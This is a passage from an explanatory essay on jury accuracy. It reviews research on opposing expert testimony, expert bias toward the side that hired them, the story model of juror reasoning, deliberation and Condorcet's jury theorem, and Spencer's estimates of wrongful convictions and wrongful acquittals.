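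Screening by judges may even make jurors less careful. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe an experiment in which people found expert evidence more persuasive when they believed a judge had admitted it at trial. Jurors may assume that the judge checked the evidence in a way he wasn't able to.

### Better judgment or more distrust

An opposing expert might supply the knowledge that lawyers and jurors lack. The best result would be sensitisation, where jurors get better at telling sound evidence from unsound. The alternative is general scepticism, where they trust all the evidence less. Suppose jurors accept 70% of sound studies and 70% of flawed ones. If hearing an opposing expert lowers only the figure for flawed studies, to 30%, the expert has sensitised them. If both figures fall to 40%, the jurors are no better at telling the studies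 apart, and a party with a sound study has lost as much as a party with a flawed one.

Levett and Kovera (2008) found that an opposing expert made mock jurors sceptical of expert testimony in general. The jurors read a criminal trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either did or didn't discuss the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, whether or not the defence research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. Jurors who read the criticism of methods rated a sound study slightly above one with no control group, but the difference was marginally significant.

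According to Kovera, the disagreement made jurors doubt that scientists generally accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) ran three studies with different cases and again found scepticism towards all the experts. She also tested ways to improve the opposing testimony, but the results were inconclusive. A single expert can have a similar effect. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes an experiment in which expert testimony about false confessions made jurors less likely to convict, whether or not the police had used false evidence to get the confession.

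General scepticism can still lead to a correct verdict. If the jurors in Ray Krone's second trial had disbelieved every dentist, they would have had little other evidence against him. But scepticism favours the side without the burden of proof. A company whose product has harmed people can win by hiring an expert to contradict the victims' sound research, even if the jurors believe neither side's experts. This is the "jamming" that Minozzi described, with scientists as the senders.

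### When a challenge helps

Austin and Kovera (2015) found that well-informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise the problem with a study that had no control group. Other experiments in Kovera's review found no such benefit when the problem was a test that didn't measure what it was supposed to or gave inconsistent results.

A missing control group may be easier to explain. A lawyer can ask how the expert knows what the men would have done without seeing the advertisements, and a juror can see that he doesn't. She would find it harder to judge whether an intelligence test's reliability score is too low. This fits the experiment with mathematics problems, in which the paid rivals' reasons helped listeners only when the problems were easy.

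Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the influence of Daubert's cross-examination safeguard on attorneys' and jurors' judgments*, gave 95 lawyers a case involving an intelligence test. The lawyers rated the test lower when it was unreliable, but they didn't write cross-examination questions that would expose the problem. When the flaw was that the tester's expectations might have affected the scores, some lawyers did write questions about it. In a second study, cross-examination that properly explained the flaws did not make jurors better at evaluating the test.

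In an experiment by Jones and Kovera (2015), the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in a study and show how these flaws undermined its conclusions. This sensitised the jurors, which ordinary opposing testimony had not done.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had 192 students listen to a trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a man's cancer. One side's expert presented a sound study of rats and the other side's presented a flawed one. Lawyers questioned both experts about their pay and credentials. Half the students also heard the expert with the flawed study questioned about its flaws. All the students then discussed the case in groups of six. Afterwards, those who had heard about the flaws rated the credibility of the expert with the sound study at 5.1 out of 6 and that of the other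 expert at 3.5. The remaining students' ratings were 4.8 and 4.4.

Before the discussions, neither group had rated the sound expert much above the flawed one, so the questions about methods seem to have helped mostly by giving the students something useful to discuss. But Salerno and colleagues criticised only the flawed study's methods. In a real trial, the other lawyer would have attacked the sound study too, perhaps just as convincingly. The juries' decisions are also puzzling. Salerno and colleagues report that 19 of the 32 juries failed to agree on the verdict that the better science supported, even though the students' individual ratings clearly favoured it.

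### Rebutting a fingerprint match

Mitchell and Garrett (2021) found the largest effects in *Battling to a draw*. They presented a mock robbery trial to 1,716 jury-eligible adults. Some heard a prosecution expert say that a fingerprint was the defendant's, and some of that group also heard one of three defence experts.

| Fingerprint testimony | Jurors voting to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
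| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, then a defence expert on how comparisons can go wrong | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, then a defence expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, then a defence expert who said the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

An opposing expert can change jurors' minds, and the last two almost cancelled out the prosecution's evidence. But Mitchell and Garrett didn't vary whether the match was correct, so their results can't show whether the jurors became more accurate.

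Suppose jurors respond to the last defence expert in the same way whether he is right or wrong. They convict 76 of every 100 defendants without him and 32 with him. His testimony therefore causes 44 more mistakes if all 100 are guilty and prevents 44 if all are innocent. Overall, he reduces mistakes only if more than half of the defendants in such cases are innocent. The truth would have an advantage if defence lawyers found it harder to hire an expert to deny a correct match than to deny a false one. Whether they do depends on how honest and independent the experts are.

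The effect of a rebuttal also depended on whether jurors thought a false conviction or a false acquittal was the worse mistake. *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work, gives results for jurors who heard that the print was too poor to compare. Those more worried about false acquittals put the chance of guilt at 69% on average, compared with 55% among those more worried about false convictions.

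### Judging the expert instead of the method

Jurors who can't evaluate a method may look instead at the expert using it. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) tested this in mock trials funded by the National Institute of Justice, the U.S. Justice Department's research agency. One case depended on a bite mark and the other on fingerprints. The 876 participants in Phoenix, many of them excused from real jury service, watched filmed trials in groups of six to eight and then deliberated.

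In the first experiment, the examiner's experience affected the credibility of the forensic evidence more than any other factor. Whether anyone had scientifically tested his method made no overall difference, even after the jurors deliberated. Schweitzer points out that no evidence shows experienced forensic examiners are more accurate than inexperienced ones.

The examiner's confidence directly affected verdicts, but his experience did not. In the second experiment, jurors were more than three times as likely to vote guilty when the examiner said the defendant was definitely the source of the mark as when he said only that it was "consistent" with him. In the third, the examiner's admission that people in his field sometimes make mistakes weakened the bite-mark evidence but slightly strengthened the fingerprint evidence. Schweitzer thinks jurors' existing beliefs about each kind of evidence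 explain the difference.

### One expert for each side

Trials can also mislead jurors about how many experts agree. If 95 of 100 specialists think a chemical is harmless, someone suing its manufacturer needs only one of the other five to testify. The jurors then see two qualified people who disagree. Critics of journalism call the same problem false balance.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether people can correct for this when they know exactly how expert opinion divides. He showed 393 people statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on. One was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the economists agreed with it, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Everyone saw the vote percentages, and some also read a short comment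 from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

The comments added no information about how the panel had divided. Participants were asked how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion, which can be calculated from the percentages as 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. But people who read the two comments saw less agreement among the economists on questions that were nearly settled. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On questions that divided the panel, such as the minimum wage, the comments made little difference.

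The effect was small in some of Koehler's other experiments, which used film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked a film and then estimated its average score out of 100. For good films, their average guess was 90.0 from the counts alone and 88.4 when they also read the best and worst reviews. When Koehler made people rate each review first, the gap grew to about five points. He suggests that conflicting comments may matter more when they attract more attention than the statistics do. Jurors hear experts argue for hours and may never learn how many others in the field agree with each side.

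Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, not what people believed themselves. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that telling an audience where most experts stand reduced some of the uncertainty caused by reports of conflicting claims. This information can therefore partly correct false balance, but adversarial procedure gives the side with the minority view no reason to provide it.

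### Experts lean towards whoever hires them

A party can look for an expert who already agrees with it, but an initially neutral expert may also drift towards the party's view. In a 2013 experiment, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*). The files described four repeat sex offenders, and the experts used two standard tools to assess each offender's risk of reoffending, according to PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts*. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

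Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was about 0.85 standard deviations, which means a typical prosecution expert rated the offender as riskier than about 80% of defence experts did. The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so lawyers choosing friendly experts can't explain the difference. Murrie believes the bias is unconscious.

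In real cases, experts can choose which side to work for, which probably adds to the problem. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, suggests that experts' existing attitudes may influence that choice. Opposite leanings may cancel out when a judge can average two experts' risk scores, but not when the experts disagree about whether a fingerprint matches.

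The bias can also affect an expert's reasons without changing his conclusion. In a more recent experiment by Otzipka and Volbert, participants evaluated the credibility of a statement for one side or the other. The two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more. A structured method for comparing competing hypotheses did not make the participants' choice of evidence more balanced. A juror who listens closely to such an expert's reasons could be more misled than one who hears only the conclusion.

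Lawyers also put pressure on experts. *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence* (Diamond and Lempert, 2025) reviews a survey of 85 experts from the early 1990s. In it, 57% agreed that lawyers urge their experts to be less tentative, and 77% agreed that lawyers manipulate their experts to weaken unfavourable testimony and strengthen favourable testimony. Schweitzer's finding about confident examiners suggests why lawyers would want less tentative testimony. In Diamond and Lempert's own surveys, most experts considered the legal system at least somewhat successful in dealing with science. Professional experts, who are the most likely to make a living from testifying, had the most favourable views.

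Hiding the client's identity from the expert should prevent the bias that Murrie and colleagues produced, since their experimental conditions differed only in who the experts believed had hired them. But a lawyer who disliked the report could still discard it and hire another expert.

### Stricter judges

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in U.S. federal courts. Since December 2023 it has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. These include a sufficient factual basis, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The committee that drafted the amendment explained that many courts had wrongly left some of these questions to the jury. The amended rule therefore relies less on the safeguards that *Daubert* described.

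It should help most when a judge can check the problem without scientific training. In May 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages in *EcoFactor v. Google*, a patent case in which a jury had awarded $20 million. EcoFactor's expert had testified that other companies had agreed to pay a particular royalty rate, but the judges read the licence agreements and found they did not support him.

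Judges can't evaluate a scientific study just by reading it closely. If they are as poor at telling good studies from bad as Kovera and McAuliff found, a stricter rule may lead them to exclude more of both. That would be general scepticism, applied before the jury hears the evidence. State courts, which hear most American criminal trials, also have their own rules. Diamond and Lempert describe a Pennsylvania judge who refused to hold a hearing on whether bite-mark evidence was valid, because the state's test applied only to new kinds of science and bite-mark evidence was not new. By then, DNA had exonerated at least 24 people in cases that used bite-mark evidence. A higher court later overturned her decision.

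### Neutral panels

Judges can also appoint their own experts, though Hans and Saks note that they do so only occasionally. The best-known example comes from the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In the early 1990s, thousands of women claimed that silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Each side had its own experts, and some juries awarded millions of dollars.

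In 1996 Sam Pointer, the judge coordinating the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists, one each from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They reviewed the published research, and lawyers for both sides could question them. In 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent American advisory body, reached the same conclusion in 1999.

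That agreement is good evidence that the panel read the research correctly. The panel could also describe the evidence as a whole, which two partisan experts have little reason to do. But the panel took two years, and one major manufacturer, Dow Corning, had already filed for bankruptcy in 1995. The women's lawyers also objected that one panel member had financial ties to another manufacturer.

A neutral expert who is wrong may do more damage than a partisan one if, as Diamond and Zeisel suggested, listeners are less on guard against him. The panel's success in the implant litigation also doesn't show how often such panels are right, since it is a single case, and one large enough to justify an unusual amount of work. But scientific reviews have corrected courts in other fields. Hans and Saks report that examiners gave up voiceprint identification and matching bullets by their lead content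 after scientific reviewers, not courts, found no sound basis for either.

### Experts who testify together

Australian courts often have opposing experts testify at the same time, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then sit together in court, answer the judge's questions and question each other.

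This could help with the problem Austin found, since an expert is more likely than a lawyer to know which question will expose an unreliable test. The joint statement also shows the judge how much the two experts agree on, which separate testimony can hide. But support for the practice comes mainly from the opinions of judges and experts who have used it, usually in cases without a jury. Their satisfaction doesn't show that decisions became more accurate. If the court hears only one expert from each side, the judge still can't tell whether the rest of the field agrees with one of them.

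## How jurors weigh evidence and deliberate

After the lawyers and witnesses have finished, each juror has to work out what probably happened. This is difficult because jurors hear testimony witness by witness, not in the order of events. A police officer may describe finding a body days before a neighbour describes the quarrel that led to the killing. The jurors then have to turn their separate conclusions into a single verdict.

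### Making a story out of testimony

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argue that jurors make sense of the evidence by building a story. Their theory, the story model, is still one of the most accurate accounts of how jurors decide, according to *Diverging Decisions?* (2025). Hastie and Pennington's *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996) explains the theory and applies it to Simpson's trial, in which a jury acquitted the former football star of murdering his ex-wife and another man.

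According to the model, jurors build a story from the evidence rather than simply adding up the points for and against the defendant. They arrange the testimony they believe into a sequence of events, connect the events through people's motives, and fill the gaps with what they know about similar situations. The judge then tells them what each verdict requires, and they choose the one that best fits their story.

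Jurors prefer a story that explains most of the evidence, a quality Hastie and Pennington call coverage. They also look for coherence, meaning the story doesn't contradict itself or accepted facts, matches their idea of how the world works and has no important parts missing. They accept a story if it is the only one that meets these criteria, but if several do, they are less sure of any of them.

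In the Simpson trial, the prosecution told a single story that ran from a violent marriage to the killings and a hurried flight to Chicago. The defence offered several stories, including one in which a racist detective planted Simpson's blood. Hastie and Pennington suggest that African American jurors found this story more plausible because they knew of more cases of police misconduct. They made this analysis after the verdict and call it speculative.

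If the story model is right, a true account has some advantages because it can't conflict with other true facts and should explain more of the evidence than a false one. But real events sometimes involve coincidences, which make a story less convincing, and a liar can leave them out. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington add that jurors focus too much on whether a story is coherent and too little on whether its sources are credible.

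The best evidence for the model comes from two experiments that OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) summarises. Pennington and Hastie condensed a real case into 119 statements. A man called Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell, and the prosecution said it was murder while the defence said it was self-defence.

In the first experiment, people read the statements, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered more statements that followed from it but that they had never read. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. The verdict came before the test, so it could have affected their memories. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) describes later theories in which jurors' preferences and their view of the evidence reinforce each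 other.

The second experiment changed only the order of the statements. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of participants voted guilty. When the defence had the story order and the prosecution did not, 31% did. This 47-point difference came from the order of the evidence, not from what Johnson had done. Equally capable lawyers might both use story order, but if only one does, that side gains an advantage whether or not it is right.

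The order in which the two sides present their evidence may matter less. In Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), 159 people read four pieces of evidence from each side of a criminal case. Those who gave an opinion after every piece put the chance of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution went last and 48% when the defence did. Those who considered each side's evidence as a whole showed no reliable difference. Jurors may be more like the second group because they give their verdict at the end, although some may keep a running opinion.

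In an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen, described in Hastie's *What's the story?* (2008), mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. An innocent defendant with little evidence to support his account might therefore do better to attack the prosecution's story than to tell his own.

Jurors can also build an accurate story and match it to the wrong verdict. In one of Hastie and Pennington's cases, the judge's instructions said that a man claiming self-defence must have tried every means of avoiding the fight. Jurors often misread the law and concluded that he had lost the right to defend himself because he should never have gone to the place where the fight happened.

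### When sentiment fills the gap

The strength of the evidence generally predicts verdicts better than anything about the jurors. Farrell's *Liberation reconsidered* cites research on 38 sexual assault cases in which jurors' decisions depended mainly on the evidence. The characteristics of the victim and the defendant mattered less, and jurors' attitudes explained little of the outcome.

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel proposed an explanation of when sentiment does matter. They asked more than 500 judges to report on 3,576 jury trials, say how they would have decided each case and explain any disagreement with the jury. According to Erlanger's review, *Jury Research in America*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed about 54% of the disagreements to the evidence, 29% to jurors' feelings about the law, 11% to their feelings about the defendant and 6% to other causes.

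Kalven and Zeisel noticed that evidence and sentiment often influenced jurors together. Their liberation hypothesis is that jurors follow the evidence when it is clear, but that close evidence frees them to follow their sentiments. The jurors may believe they are only resolving a doubt about the facts. Suppose a shop assistant is charged with stealing from an employer who had cheated her of wages. If a camera recorded her taking the money, the jurors will probably convict her even if they feel sorry for her. If the till might have been miscounted, their sympathy may make a miscount seem more likely.

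Farrell points out that Kalven and Zeisel relied entirely on judges' guesses about why juries had disagreed with them. A judge who was sure of a defendant's guilt might have attributed an acquittal to sympathy when the jurors had found a real weakness in the evidence.

Attitudes seem to matter in some contested cases. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* (2025) reports on 156 mock jurors who considered a real rape trial in which the two sides disputed consent. Before deliberating, men and people who more strongly endorsed rape myths were less likely to vote guilty. But a statistical model that included these and other personal characteristics classified only 64% of the votes correctly. The study had no clear-cut case for comparison, so it can't show that attitudes mattered more because the evidence was close.

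Opposing advocates can make a lopsided case look closer than it is, as the law students did in the experiment by Lind and colleagues. If the liberation hypothesis is correct, lawyers who do this may leave jurors freer to decide the case on sentiment.

### The first vote usually decides

Deliberation could correct these individual mistakes, but it seldom changes the verdict that most jurors favored at the start. Erlanger, citing studies going back to 1940, reports that the majority on the first ballot wins in about 90% of cases. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003) reports the same figure from a later review.

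Hans and her colleagues also surveyed jurors from 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. In 89 cases a strong majority favoured conviction on the first vote, and 11 of those juries acquitted. In 71 cases a strong majority favoured acquittal on the first vote, and three of those juries convicted.

These reversals suggest that it is easier to talk a jury out of convicting than into it, though the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance. Mock juries show the pattern more clearly. They acquitted 94% of the time when two thirds of their members favoured acquittal, but convicted only 67% of the time when two thirds favoured conviction. This may be because a juror arguing for acquittal only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. Real juries look less lenient. Among those that began evenly split, 5 out of 10 convicted in one study and 17 out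 of 24 in another.

Juries often talk a good deal before their first vote. In the survey by Hans and colleagues, only about two jurors in ten said their jury voted right at the start, while four in ten said the first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later. Some persuasion has probably happened before the first vote, so the success of first majorities is weaker evidence that deliberation has little effect than Kalven and Zeisel took it to be.

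The 90% figure also doesn't show whether majorities win because they are right. A minority might give in because it has heard a better argument or because it is tired of being outnumbered. To tell which, researchers need a question with a known answer.

### Problems where one person can convince the rest

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished between two kinds of group task. An intellective task, like a sum or a logic puzzle, has what he and Ellis called "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". A judgemental task, such as deciding which of two paintings is better, has no answer that everyone would accept as proved. Many tasks fall between the two.

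The Wason card task is an intellective task. In one version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people correctly choose E but forget the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. Many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

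When Moshman and Geil gave people this task in 1998, about 9% solved it alone, compared with 70% of groups that discussed it, according to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024). Two later studies found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used a different puzzle to find out why groups do so well. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell because they don't know whether Linda is married.

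Among the Swiss students in the analysis, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. Eleven groups had at least one member who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single person convinced companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Researchers call this pattern "truth wins". (Trouche and colleagues excluded one group that had rejected a member's correct answer, because it argued reasonably that widowed people may be neither married nor unmarried.)

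Confidence doesn't explain these results, because the most confident person in four of the eleven groups had the wrong answer. In a separate online experiment, people read a single written argument against their own answer. Of 166 people with the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle switched to the wrong one.

The readers were also responding to the logic of the argument. Trouche and colleagues changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person, which is impossible to tell. They showed people the same arguments as before, so the one that had been sound was now wrong. Of the 26 people who had correctly answered that it was impossible to tell, only one changed her mind. This is close to sensitisation, since people accepted an argument when it was sound and rejected nearly the same words when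 it wasn't.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Even on intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, groups don't always choose it. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In another study, people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes lacked the confidence to mention it.

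Groups can also reinforce a mistake that most of their members find natural. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. One argument said that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because on these premises every writer could be a famous woman who isn't an actress. Groups did better than individuals overall, but on invalid arguments with believable conclusions they were right only about 50% of the time, compared with 61% for individuals. A second study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

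This is worrying for juries because the story model also predicts that jurors will favour whatever sounds plausible. If a false story matches what most of them believe about the world, discussion may only strengthen their belief in it.

### What counting votes can do

Most questions in a jury room are harder to settle by proof than a logic puzzle. A juror who thinks a witness was lying can describe the witness's manner but can't prove the lie. A group may still judge such questions more accurately than its average member because individual mistakes cancel out. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this happens.

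Suppose each of *n* jurors chooses between two verdicts and has the same chance *p* of being right. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that one juror's error makes another's no more likely. If *n* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* jurors are right. With three jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this figure approaches 100% as the group grows if *p* is above one half, and zero if *p* is below it.

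| Number of jurors | Majority right if each juror is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each juror is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 12, with a coin toss to settle ties | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

A majority vote is more accurate than a single juror's judgment when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. But when the evidence misleads jurors, for example because an impressive expert is wrong, each can easily be right less than half the time, and voting then makes the verdict less accurate.

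Criminal juries usually have to be unanimous, so the theorem doesn't describe them directly. If twelve jurors judged independently and each was right 60% of the time, all twelve would start on the correct side in only about two trials in a thousand. But juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority, so the quality of verdicts depends heavily on how likely that majority is to be right.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Jurors sit through the same trial, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. Suppose the evidence is sound in 70% of trials and misleading in the other 30%, and each juror is right 75% of the time when it is sound and 25% of the time when it is misleading. The average juror is still right 60% of the time, but a majority of twelve is right only 69% of the time, compared with 75% when their errors were independent. Adding jurors could not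 raise this above 70%, because even a very large jury would almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

Jurors with different backgrounds may share fewer mistakes, since they use different experiences to fill the gaps in a story, but they will still share any mistake that comes from the evidence itself.

### When discussion helps

Discussion can make jurors' errors less independent. If eleven jurors adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first, the jury is only as accurate as that one person and loses the 15 points of accuracy that voting would have added. Discussion has to improve the jurors' opinions enough to make up for this loss.

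When an answer can be demonstrated, discussion can easily make a group more accurate than a vote would. If twelve people each have a 22% chance of solving a puzzle, as in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, and they vote without talking, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. But there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has the answer, and if that person can always convince the others, the group will also be right 95% of the time.

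The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion improves reasoning when people disagree but share the same incentives and argue with open minds. Jurors are better placed than the opposing lawyers to have this kind of discussion, because the lawyers want different outcomes while most jurors have nothing to gain from either verdict.

Jurors can settle some disputes in a trial by pointing to the evidence. A juror may notice that a receipt shows the defendant was across town ten minutes before the crime, and ask the others to look at it. She needs time to explain why it matters, and requiring a unanimous verdict gives the others a reason to listen. When the U.S. Supreme Court allowed majority verdicts in state criminal trials in 1972, Justice William Douglas objected that jurors could stop debating as soon as enough of them agreed. Hans and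 colleagues report that juries under majority rule examine the evidence less thoroughly. The Court reversed its position in 2020.

Unanimity also lets a mistaken juror block a verdict. But in Kalven and Zeisel's data, most hung juries had been substantially divided at the start, even if only one or two people held out to the end. Judges also reported hung juries in 10% of trials where the evidence was close, compared with 2% of trials where the evidence was clear and easy to understand.

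When nobody can demonstrate the right answer, a group's main advantage over one person is that its members may make different mistakes. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* notes that open discussion lets people pool what they know but can make their judgments less independent. A private vote before discussion would at least record what each juror thought separately. It would not have helped much at Krone's 1996 trial, because all the jurors had heard the same dentists.

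## How often verdicts are correct

Research on jurors shows how a jury can go wrong, but not how often real juries do. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing verdicts with the opinions of the judges who heard the same trials, counting convicted people who later proved to be innocent, and asking doctors to review malpractice claims.

### What agreement between judge and jury implies

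Kalven and Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard, which gave a second opinion on each verdict. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison about fifty years later in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) survey of felony trials that Hans and her colleagues had drawn on. The judges were asked to record their own verdict before the jury returned. The table leaves out hung juries.

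| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the earlier trials and 77% of the later ones. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because both usually convict. In the later trials, judges would have convicted 82% of the defendants and juries convicted 70%. Verdicts chosen at random at those rates would agree about 62% of the time.

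When a judge and jury disagree on a verdict, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in 23 trials out of 100, they make at least 23 mistakes between them, and more if they are ever both wrong when they agree. The less accurate of the two makes at least half of those mistakes, so it is right in at most 88.5% of trials.

Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out a tighter estimate. Suppose judge and jury have the same chance *p* of being right, and an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The agreement rate *r* is therefore

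*r* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which gives *p* = ½(1 + √(2*r* − 1)).

For *r* = 0.77, *p* is about 0.87, so roughly one jury verdict in eight is wrong. For Kalven and Zeisel's trials, *p* is about 0.89.

The equation has a second solution. A judge and jury who were each right only 13% of the time would also agree in 77% of trials, because they would usually make the same mistake. Agreement rates can't rule this out, so the estimate assumes that verdicts are right more often than wrong.

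Spencer's full estimator allows for a judge who is more accurate than the jury and for errors that the two share. Setting both adjustments to zero gives the simple formula above. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries in the later trials falls from 87% to 82%. Spencer thinks judges are probably somewhat more accurate and shared errors are likely, so he treats 87% as an upper limit.

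Shared errors can make juries seem much more accurate than they are. Suppose that in 10 trials out of 100 a convincing but mistaken witness fools both judge and jury, and that in the other 90 they err independently. If they still agree in 77 trials overall, 67 of those agreements come from the 90 trials with independent errors. That implies that the jury is right in about 85% of the 90, or about 76 trials. Its overall accuracy is then 76%, although the simple formula still gives 87%. The bite-mark evidence against Krone could easily have misled a judge as well as the jurors.

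### Convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty

A single accuracy figure combines two very different mistakes. To separate them, Spencer used the NCSC's ratings of how strongly the evidence favoured the prosecution, which both judges and jurors had supplied. He sorted the trials by the two verdicts and the two ratings, and treated each group as a mixture of guilty and innocent defendants in unknown proportions. He then looked for the proportions and error rates that best fitted the number of trials in each group. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, reports these estimates:

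| Estimate | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 83% | 88% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 verdicts | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 verdicts | 9.8 | 1.3 |

Juries made more mistakes overall than judges would have, but they convicted fewer innocent people. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By these estimates, juries acquitted about 1.4 guilty defendants for each innocent one they convicted, while judges would have acquitted about one guilty defendant for every eight innocent ones they convicted.

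Juries were more likely to reach the wrong verdict when the defendant was innocent, but wrongful acquittals outnumbered wrongful convictions because most defendants were guilty, about 72 in 100 by the estimate in Spencer's model. A judge who convicted everyone without hearing evidence would have been right about 72% of the time, only about 11 points below the juries' 83%. But that judge would have wrongly convicted about 28 defendants per 100 trials, compared with about seven for the juries.

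The figures also imply that the prosecution won 86% of the time when the defendant was guilty and 25% of the time when he was innocent. That 61-point gap would be a large truth advantage, but it is probably an overestimate. If strong but misleading evidence persuades both judge and jury that an innocent man is guilty, the model is likely to count him as guilty and the verdict as correct.

These estimates are also uncertain. In five trials, jurors rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway, and leaving those trials out reduces the estimated share of innocent defendants convicted from 25% to 17%. Judges and juries are supposed to acquit a guilty person if the proof is inadequate, so the "innocent" group probably includes some people who committed the crime. The courts were not a random sample, and Spencer wrote that the estimates "are no basis for action other than future studies."

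### How many people on death row are innocent

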